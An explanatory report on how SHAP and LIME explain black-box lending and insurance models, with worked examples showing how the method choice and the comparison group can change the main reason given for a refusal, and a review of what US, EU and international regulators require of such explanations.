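# SHAP and LIME as safeguards for black-box financial models, and how far they can be manipulated

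## How SHAP and LIME explain a lending decision

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explain a machine-learning model's output for a particular input. Each method gives every input variable a number showing how far it pushed the output up or down. Researchers at the University of Washington published LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. Lenders, insurers and their supervisors have since adopted both methods to justify and check decisions based on models too complicated to interpret directly.

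A lender that scores applicants by computer begins with records of past loans. Each record lists the borrower's features, such as income, existing debt, missed payments and the age of the oldest account, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm uses these records to build a function, *f*, that estimates the probability of repayment or default from a new applicant's features. The lender then compares the estimate with a cut-off. In a conventional scorecard, the function adds up the points for each feature, so a loan officer can see which feature led to a rejection.

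Many newer models have no such table of points. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, each of which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no splits (debt above some amount, no missed payment in the past year). A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and non-linear steps. In both, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates borrowers for whom a short credit history raises the risk of default if they use little of their available credit and lowers it if they use a lot. A tree ensemble can learn this pattern, which a fixed number of points for "short credit history" cannot express. But the resulting model is a black box, meaning that its path from inputs to output is too complex, or too secret, for a person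 to follow.

One response to black-box models is to use only interpretable models, whose own structure serves as the explanation. The other is to keep the black box and add an explainer, a separate method that explains the model's output. SHAP and LIME are post hoc explainers, meaning that they work on a finished model by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes between local and global explanations. A local explanation identifies the inputs that drove one output, which is what a refused customer wants. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, which matters more to the people who build, validate or regulate it. SHAP and LIME are primarily local methods, but analysts can get a global picture by collecting the explanations of many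 individual cases. The paper also lists a third post hoc technique, the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.

### LIME

A complicated function can still be nearly straight near any one point. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which relies on this, and demonstrated it mostly on text and images by switching words or patches of a picture on and off. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact version for ordinary numeric features of the kind a lender holds, using a bank's refusal of a loan as the example. It works as follows.

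1. The program takes the real applicant's record, *x*, and alters its values at random, many times over. Each altered record, *z*, is a synthetic applicant: an artificial input that exists only to see how the model responds. The random changes may follow a bell curve around the real values or spread evenly over a range.
2. The program runs every synthetic applicant through the black-box model and stores the score, *f(z)*.
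3. It gives each synthetic applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one.
4. It fits a linear model *g* to the stored scores, so that close neighbours count for more than distant ones, under a penalty that keeps the number of features small.
5. It reports the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

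$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here *G* is the family of simple models that the analyst is willing to accept, Ω(*g*) measures how complicated a candidate is, and the first term measures how badly the candidate reproduces the black box near *x*. For linear explanations on numeric features that first term is a weighted squared error, and the weights come from an exponential kernel:

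$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

*D* is the distance between two applicants, and σ, the kernel width, sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. With σ = 1, a synthetic applicant at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 gets about 0.02, so the second hardly matters. Doubling σ raises the second weight to 0.37. A person or a software default has to choose σ and the scale that determines whether an extra thousand dollars of income counts as "near", because the mathematics doesn't determine either.

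The original method handles the complexity term by capping the number of features in the explanation at *K*. It picks the *K* features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 synthetic inputs, took under three seconds on a laptop.

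LIME produces a set of slopes that estimate, for example, how much a little more debt would lower this applicant's score. The slopes may be wrong even for small changes. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model bends sharply near the applicant, no straight line will describe it faithfully, and they suggest measuring the line's fit on the synthetic applicants and showing the result to the user. Yadav and colleagues add that when the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", every neighbour of an applicant far below the cut-off gets the same refusal, so the fitted line has no variation to explain. Nair, Feng and colleagues, all then in Wells Fargo's model-risk group, raise an objection closer to lending practice in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). A refused applicant usually wants to know what separates them from people who got the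 loan, and those people may be too far from the applicant for LIME's line to be accurate.

### SHAP

SHAP explains a lending decision by dividing the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the model's features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among players whose usefulness depends on who else is playing. In SHAP, the features are the players, the gap is the winnings, and each feature's share is its attribution.

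To measure a feature's share one has to take the feature away, and most models cannot score a form with a blank in it. SHAP gets round this by substitution. The analyst supplies reference data, a set of applicants with whom to compare the person in question (the software documentation often calls it background data). To "remove" income, the program puts in the income of a reference applicant, scores the resulting mixture, and averages over the reference data. Write *v(S)* for the average score when the features in the set *S* keep the applicant's own values and all the others come from the reference data. With *d* features in all, the set *N*, the attribution of feature *i* is

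$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in score when the applicant's value of feature *i* replaces the reference value, after the features in *S* have been switched. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before *i*. The formula therefore gives the average change in score from switching feature *i* to the applicant's value, taken over every order in which the features could be switched one at a time.

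The whole SHAP calculation can be shown with a model that has only two features, income and debt, and produces a repayment score where higher is better. In this example, an applicant with low income and high debt is compared with one reference applicant who has a good income and little debt. The program needs the model's score for each of the four combinations of their incomes and debts.

| | Reference applicant's low debt | Applicant's high debt |
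|---|---|---|
| **Reference applicant's good income** | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Applicant's low income** | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The gap to explain is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. Adding income first lowers the score by 0.10, from 0.80 to 0.70, and adding debt then lowers it by 0.40, to 0.30. If debt is added first, it lowers the score by 0.20, and income then lowers it by 0.30. Averaging the two orders gives income −0.20 and debt −0.30. Nair and colleagues derive the same arithmetic from first principles, without starting from game theory, by asking how to split fairly the part of the drop that arises only because low income and high debt occur together. Here that part is 0.20, because the two features lower the score by 0.50 together but would lower it by only 0.10 and 0.20 separately. The Shapley rule assigns half of this 0.20 to each feature.

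The attributions add up to the gap exactly, whatever the model. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i$$

where φ₀ is the average score of the reference data. They also ask for missingness (a feature absent from the input gets no attribution) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or no less, in every combination, its attribution must not fall). They prove that among explanations of this additive form only the Shapley values satisfy all three. That theorem did much to set SHAP apart from its rivals, LIME included. It is easy to read too much into it, though. The proof shows that there is one fair way to divide the gap once somebody has fixed the function *v*. It does not say how to fix *v*, and Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, compared four methods that all appeal to Shapley's axioms and found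 that they gave markedly different attributions for the same input, even with exact computation.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Two features need four scores per reference applicant, three need eight, and twenty need more than a million. Practical software therefore takes shortcuts.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, works with any model and turns out to be a relative of LIME. The program draws a sample of feature combinations, scores the corresponding synthetic applicants, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The difference lies in the weights. LIME's depend on distance and on a width that somebody chose. KernelSHAP's depend only on *s*, the number of features that keep the applicant's values:

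$$\pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for *s* = 0 and *s* = *d*, so the fitted line must pass through both the reference score and the applicant's score. Lundberg and Lee prove that, with these weights, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values.

In the loan example, KernelSHAP's line must pass through 0.80 and 0.30 and come as close as it can to 0.70 and 0.60, which again gives −0.20 for income and −0.30 for debt. LIME's kernel gives different coefficients for the same four scores if distance is the square root of the number of features changed and the sparsity penalty is left out. With σ = 1 they are −0.25 and −0.35, which before rounding add up to a gap of 0.59, while the real gap is 0.50. A very narrow kernel pushes them towards −0.30 and −0.40, and a very wide one brings them back to the Shapley values. Debt has the larger effect in every case,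 but the sizes of both effects depend on the kernel width, which the applicant never sees.

TreeSHAP gains speed by working only on tree models, where a feature can influence the score only through the splits that use it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) set out an algorithm that descends each tree once while tracking the proportion of all feature combinations that would end in each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. KernelSHAP relies on sampling, so two runs can differ slightly. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, stress that TreeSHAP's results are exact. They estimated that low-noise explanations of one medical dataset by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time. TreeSHAP's speed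 makes global use feasible, because an analyst can explain every applicant in a portfolio and then rank features by the average size of their attributions.

### Interventional and conditional SHAP

KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP can also disagree for a reason that has nothing to do with speed. There are two ways to fill in a missing feature. The interventional version draws the replacement from the reference data without regard to what else is known about the applicant. The conditional version (some authors say observational) draws it only from people who resemble the applicant on the features already in place:

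$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

If income is missing for a 22-year-old applicant with one credit card, the interventional version will sometimes insert the income of a surgeon in her fifties, while the conditional version will insert the incomes of other young people with one card. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree only when the features are statistically independent, which they are not in credit records. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula, but KernelSHAP treats the features as independent, which makes it interventional in practice. TreeSHAP by default uses the structure of the trees to approximate the conditional version, and an option switches it to the interventional one. A bank that reports only "SHAP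 values" therefore hasn't specified which version it computed.

Merrick and Taly show why the choice of version matters with a removals firm's toy hiring model, which recommends every man and no woman. In their made-up population, 10% of applicants are women, none of whom lift well, 50% are men who lift well and 40% are men who do not. A man who lifts well scores 1 against an average of 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to explain. The interventional version of SHAP assigns all of it to sex. The conditional version assigns 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, because everyone who lifts well in this population is male. An auditor who relied on the conditional figures would conclude that the firm weighs strength and sex equally, even though the model never uses lifting.

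Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the interventional and conditional versions suit different purposes. Interventional attributions give zero to any feature the model ignores, which makes them true to the model. Conditional attributions are true to the data because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. Spreading credit this way can help detect discrimination. Suppose a lender has deleted a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex that the law forbids using as the basis for a decision. The model may still use it indirectly through a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about it. A conditional analysis that includes the deleted trait can give it a non-zero attribution and so expose the link.

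Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version for explaining a refusal, and they tested it on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They fitted a logistic regression for default, ranked each applicant's features by each version, and then set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking. However, the test is not fully independent of the method, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution equals its coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average, which is also how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average. The experiment confirms that the interventional version tracks the model, but an applicant cannot always change one feature without changing others.

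### Applicants who may not exist

Both methods probe the model by having it score synthetic applicants. LIME creates these by changing values at random, while interventional SHAP combines values from two records. Neither checks that the resulting values are consistent with each other, so many of the synthetic applicants are unlike anyone who would apply for a loan.

Changing one field of a credit record can make the record inconsistent, because some fields are calculated from others. Sudjianto and Burakov simulate an applicant with a credit limit of $30,809, a balance of $16,229 and therefore a utilisation of 53%. If only the limit is replaced with $15,936, the average in one of their comparison groups, the balance exceeds the limit but the recorded utilisation is still 53%. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by swapping limit, balance and utilisation together as a block. They did not check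 whether combinations across blocks are plausible, such as one person's long record of missed payments joined to another's new credit file.

The model still scores unrealistic inputs, and the attribution treats those scores like any others. But the lender trained and tested its model on real applicants, so there is no assurance that it behaves sensibly on other inputs. A model could even follow one rule for realistic records and another for unrealistic ones, and an explainer that scores mostly unrealistic records would then describe the wrong rule. The conditional version of SHAP uses more realistic records, but it can credit features the model doesn't use. It is also harder to calculate, because it requires estimating how every feature is distributed given every combination of the others.

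### The choice of comparison group

SHAP's explanation also depends on whom the applicant is compared with, even when none of the inputs are odd. In the example with four scores, we can keep the same model and applicant but compare her with someone who has a good income and the same high debt. That person scores 0.60, so the gap is now −0.30. Because the two debts are equal, substituting one for the other doesn't change the score. SHAP therefore assigns −0.30 to income and 0 to debt, even though debt was the main reason for her low score under the first comparison.

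Both sets of numbers are correct. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats Shapley attributions as explanations of why a model gave one score rather than another, and the two comparisons use different reference scores. Merrick and Taly prove that when the reference data is a whole group, the attributions are the average of those computed against each member separately. If half the group resembles the first reference applicant and half the second, the attribution is −0.25 for income and −0.15 for debt. Income counts for more than debt once more than a quarter of the group has the high debt.

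Such averages can hide large effects. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average attribution close to zero because positive and negative values cancelled, although it was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. They also explained a refused LendingClub application from a high-income borrower, whose estimated risk of default was 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the attributions of credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all rounded to zero. When they used only accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, the three attributions rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Changing the comparison group therefore changed the supporting reasons but not the main one, the number of recently opened accounts, which had an attribution of 0.10 in the first comparison and 0.11 in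 the second.

Changing the comparison group can also change the main reason given for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov trained a tree ensemble on simulated credit files and used Shapley attribution to explain its refusals against two groups of applicants who had only just passed. One group was a random sample, and the other contained those most similar to the refused applicant, meaning that the model's trees sorted them into the same leaves. Switching from the first group to the second changed the leading factor for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the group fixed but replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%. In this experiment, the choice of group therefore affected the leading factor much more than the model's errors did.

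They picked the applicant with the $30,809 limit because she is their most extreme case. She also has one account more than 90 days overdue. The attributions below are in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default, so a positive attribution means higher risk.

| | Random near-passing group | Most similar near-passing group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
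| Revolving credit (limit, balance, utilisation) | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total gap, all features | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Only 54% of the random group had ever fallen 30 days behind on an account, and on average they used as much of their credit as she did, so her missed payments stand out. Everyone in the similar group had fallen behind, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so her credit use stands out instead. The gap to explain is nearly the same in both columns.

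Nair and colleagues list several ways to pick a reference point for a refused applicant. They report that the common practice is to use a point with very favourable values on every feature, but they think the median of accepted applicants is more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point at which the decision would flip, though this point varies between applicants and may be hard to justify to customers. They leave the choice open, remarking that "any reference point will work for our methodology". This is arithmetically correct, because the attributions will add up to the gap whichever reference the lender picks.

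## What regulators and courts ask of explanations

A lender that explains refusals with SHAP must choose a version of the method and a comparison group, and these choices can change the main reason it gives. Financial rules leave most of these choices to the lender. Supervisors and courts still count explanations as a safeguard because an explanation lets staff and examiners question a model before it causes a loss or a legal violation, and gives refused applicants a chance to correct an error, contest the decision or apply again on better terms.

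How much protection an explanation requirement gives depends on its wording. It may name a method or leave the choice open. It may require evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches what the model does, or accept any explanation that sounds reasonable. It may address only the tool's flaws in honest use, or also address firms that tamper with the tool to hide how they make decisions.

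### Insurance supervisors

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members from more than 200 jurisdictions, recommends SHAP and LIME by name. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that a model nobody understands may discriminate unlawfully without anyone noticing. It may also underprice some group of risks, so that the insurer collects too little in premiums to pay the claims. The IAIS therefore advises supervisors to require meaningful explanations from insurers, above all where a system can have a material effect on consumers or on the insurer's solvency.

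Insurers can comply by deploying only simple models, or by keeping complex ones in the background to challenge and fine-tune traditional calculations. Alternatively, the use of a complex model "could be conditional on" tools such as Shapley values or LIME. The IAIS suggests SHAP for explaining why an insurer approved or denied a claim, and LIME for explaining risk scores in underwriting, so that insurers can justify premiums to customers and regulators.

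This is advice, since IAIS application papers contain no new requirements. IAIS notes that these tools have limitations, which insurers must consider and document, and it suggests using a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools fall short. But its chapter on explainability doesn't describe the technical limitations or how to measure them. An insurer could follow the advice by writing down that SHAP is imperfect, without testing whether its explanations are faithful.

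The chapter's sample explanation for underwriting shows how much information can be lost when SHAP values are turned into an explanation for a customer. The customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. SHAP would instead give amounts of money, some positive and some negative. Suppose driving history adds $120, the vehicle adds $90 and location takes off $60, so the customer pays $150 more than average. If the insurer ignores the signs and divides each amount by the total of $270, location has a 22% impact. The customer can't tell from this percentage that their location lowered the premium, or which customers the insurer compared them with.

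IAIS says auditors and supervisors should get more, including the importance of each feature and the reasoning behind technical choices. Those choices could include the reference data, although the chapter doesn't mention it. An insurer that doctored its explanations would breach a general principle that information for customers must be accurate, clear and not misleading, but the chapter has no procedure for catching such an insurer. The attacks IAIS discusses, such as poisoned training data and malicious inputs, are attacks on insurers.

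### The Financial Stability Institute's five limitations

The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, published the paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues in September 2025. The paper gives their own views and is not binding. They reviewed guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States on model risk management, meaning a financial firm's rules and routines for documenting, testing and monitoring its models. Only a couple of the guidelines mentioned explainability explicitly, but most implied it. A bank can hardly document a model's logic, or have independent validators judge whether its design is sound, if nobody can explain how the model reaches its results.

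Under the same guidelines, banks should examine riskier models more closely, including opaque models used in important lines of business. The rules therefore require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. Explainers are one way to meet this requirement, and the paper lists five of their limitations that supervisors should know about. The lending examples in the table are hypothetical.

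| Limitation | What it means | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not represent the model's actual decision | The lender cites missed payments, but the model relied on credit use |
| Instability and sensitivity | A small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation | With slightly more income, the applicant's score barely moves but the main reason switches from debt to account age |
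| Inability to generalise | The explanation may not hold for a broader population | Income decided one refusal but matters little across the portfolio |
| No ground truth | There is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete | Two validators find different main reasons, and neither can prove the other wrong |
| Misleading interpretations | A misleading explanation can look plausible | A list of ordinary credit reasons conceals a proxy for race |

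Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do consider manipulation. They cite Lakkaraju and Bastani on misleading explanations of black-box models for the last limitation in their list, and elsewhere in the list Bordt and colleagues on settings where the firm and the reader of the explanation have opposing interests.

For critical decisions, they suggest that supervisors could require interpretable models or sufficiently informative explainers, probably several, since one may not be enough. A developer who prefers a complex model could have to show how much better it performs than simpler alternatives. They also propose a waiver that would let supervisors allow a model that falls somewhat short of their explainability standards if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, some of them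 by third parties, continuous monitoring of outputs, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the waiver to certain types of risk, or set a stricter minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

The paper recognises that explanations can mislead, but its safeguards mainly check the model's outputs. They would protect a bank from a model that predicts badly, but would do much less to ensure that explanations are faithful. For example, a model could mark down applicants from one neighbourhood while its explainer attributes their low scores to missed payments. That model could still return the same scores on every run, predict defaults well and never trip a circuit breaker. Using several explainers would help if they disagreed, but SHAP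 and LIME both rely on synthetic applicants, so they may miss the same problems.

### US guidance on model risk

From 2011, US banks managed their models under a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope, so the guidance covers a tree ensemble that scores loan applicants but not a chatbot that summarises their files.

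The agencies discuss explanation in their passage on conceptual soundness, the part of validation that assesses how a developer designed and built a model. They write that evaluating the theory behind the design may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others. SHAP and LIME would presumably qualify as such measures, but the agencies name neither. A bank could choose the comparison and compute no explanations. If it does use an explainer, the agencies do not instruct it to check whether the results are faithful.

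The guidance is also a weak enforcement tool. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists other documents that the agencies rescinded on the same day, including the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and the model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. The booklet was one of the few texts that dealt with explainability directly. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2021 edition required banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its purpose, and examiners to check whether the bank's risk ratings took explainability into account.

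SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force changes. It also mentions conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. Such a review could expose a developer who misleads colleagues with a flattering explanation. It would help less if the bank's management also preferred that explanation, because the reviewers work for the same bank.

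### The OCC's examiner framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC announced a framework for its bank examiners under the title *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term follows a recent executive order and covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, not only systems more capable than people. Credit decisions are among the uses listed. But the OCC (2026) explains in a footnote to the framework that its existing model risk management principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to those that are. SR 26-2 therefore remains the more important text for the credit models that lenders usually explain with SHAP.

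The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the framework's components in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Explainability is one of the factors a bank may consider when rating the risk of a particular use. Under compliance, the OCC acknowledges that a complex, opaque system may make an outcome harder to explain, but that the bank's legal obligations stay the same. The firm's summaries of the compliance and model-risk components don't mention explainers, tests of explanations or the possibility that a bank might falsify an explanation. Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

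Within weeks, Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher oversight of Wall Street, complained that the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason and leaves banks to work out for themselves how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS reported the complaint in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), which draws on the group's own statement. Phillip Basil, one of the group's directors, added that the OCC had left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

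The complaint about boards is partly right. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management "may" assign responsibilities and receive reports, but they don't have to. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a distinct risk category and doesn't require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it, yet the governance component suggests that boards may set one.

A separate law already requires US lenders to give refused applicants a reason, whatever an examiner's framework contains, so the main objection needs qualifying. Better Markets had also called, in a broader report the week before, for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. The audits would add more than the guarantee, because someone outside the lender could then compare the stated reasons with the model.

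### Adverse action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor to give its reasons when it refuses credit or takes certain other steps against an applicant or customer. Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out what this adverse action notice must contain. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, summarised the standard for members of the House Financial Services Committee. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A creditor can't just cite internal policy or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must also relate to, and accurately describe, the factors the creditor actually considered or scored.

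Regulation B requires creditors to give faithful reasons, but it doesn't prescribe a way to find them. Its Official Interpretations describe two acceptable methods for credit scoring systems. A creditor may pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, using either the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable.

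On a scorecard that simply adds up points, interventional SHAP performs the same calculation. If *g<sub>i</sub>* is the number of points for feature *i*, the attribution is the applicant's points minus the average points in the reference data:

$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

The two official methods thus correspond to SHAP with different reference data, and they can produce different results, as this invented scorecard shows.

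| | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age of oldest account** | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| **Existing debt** | 10 | 30 | 32 |

Two officially accepted methods can give different main reasons for the same applicant. Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant falls 20 points short on debt and 15 on account age, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfall is 22 points on debt and 25 on account age, so account age is the main reason.

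A tree ensemble has no separate points for each factor. SHAP supplies a substitute, which is probably part of its appeal to US lenders. But the Official Interpretations don't explain how to judge whether its results are "substantially similar" to those of a calculation that can't be done on such a model. The choice of reference data also matters more here. In the simulated credit files discussed earlier, the leading factor often changed with the comparison group, even when both groups had only just passed.

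An applicant can learn very little even from an accurate notice. Under the Official Interpretations, a creditor doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. Applicants can easily understand that reason when a longer residence always earns more points. But with a black-box model, in which the same value can help one borrower and hurt another, an applicant given the reason "length of credit history" can't tell whether a longer or shorter history would have helped.

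The duty to give accurate reasons covers deliberate falsehoods as well as careless errors. But an applicant sees only the notice and cannot query the model, so they are unlikely to discover that a stated reason is false. The National Consumer Law Center wants Congress to require lenders to tell consumers when they used an AI model against them, give specific reasons and grant a right to dispute the decision. It also wants to extend the duty to give reasons to rental housing and bank accounts, where the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires only a notice identifying the agency behind a consumer report, and only if the firm used one.

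### The consumer bureau's withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these duties to algorithms in two circulars. In May 2022 it stated that a creditor cannot excuse itself by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In September 2023 it added that specific reasons matter even more when a model uses data from outside the application or the credit file, because applicants may not expect such data to count. It also warned creditors not to rely on the reasons on its sample forms if those didn't reflect the actual decision.

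In a footnote to the 2022 circular, the CFPB noted that post hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. The CFPB did not name SHAP or LIME, but it explicitly asked for evidence of faithfulness, a kind of request that SR 26-2 does not contain.

Neither circular is still in force, because the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025 in a single batch of 67 guidance documents. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing which documents to keep, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), does not dispute the content or conclusions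 of any of the documents. In August 2026 the National Consumer Law Center still listed both circulars as rescinded, but it argues that their reasoning remains valuable because the bureau withdrew them in bulk and not on their merits.

The withdrawal left Regulation B's requirements in place, so creditors must still give accurate and specific reasons. But the bureau no longer tells them to validate the explainer that produced those reasons, and a lender could now argue that using a reputable method is enough evidence of their accuracy.

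A second change may make explanations more important. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* notes that federal enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has not included disparate-impact liability since 21 July 2026. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. The doctrine survives under the Fair Housing Act and a growing number of state laws. An examiner can test for disparate impact by comparing refusal rates between groups, without knowing how the model works. Where the doctrine no longer applies, a case is likely to depend more on whether the lender's model used a protected characteristic or a deliberate stand-in for one, which a manipulated explanation could conceal.

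### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes partly from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

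The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the assessment's logic, but the company resisted, citing trade secrets. A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much the customer was entitled to know.

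The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

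The judgment doesn't mention any software, and the Court didn't set a test for the accuracy of an explanation. But the words "actually applied" are hard to reconcile with an explanation that merely sounds plausible. LIME reports the slopes of a fitted line that the lender did not apply to anybody, so a court would still have to decide how close such an approximation must be to count as a description of the real procedure.

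The ruling on trade secrets may do more to expose a false explanation. A company must submit even protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. This procedure could allow the authority or court to compare the model's logic with the company's explanation, although the judgment did not concern manipulated explanations.

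The right chiefly covers decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. But a credit agency isn't exempt merely because a bank takes the final decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court had already held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. It does the same for AI used in risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Developers must give lenders the information they need to interpret a system's output, and must design the system so that a human overseer can interpret that output correctly with the tools available. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the lender for "clear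 and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the GDPR, this one can apply even when a human makes the final decision based on the system's output.

The Act mentions interpretation tools without naming SHAP or LIME, and it sets no standard for checking that an explanation is faithful. Its security requirements concern unauthorised outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour. But authorities could use some of their enforcement powers under the Act against a dishonest firm. They can fine companies for supplying misleading information, and they can demand a high-risk system's source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

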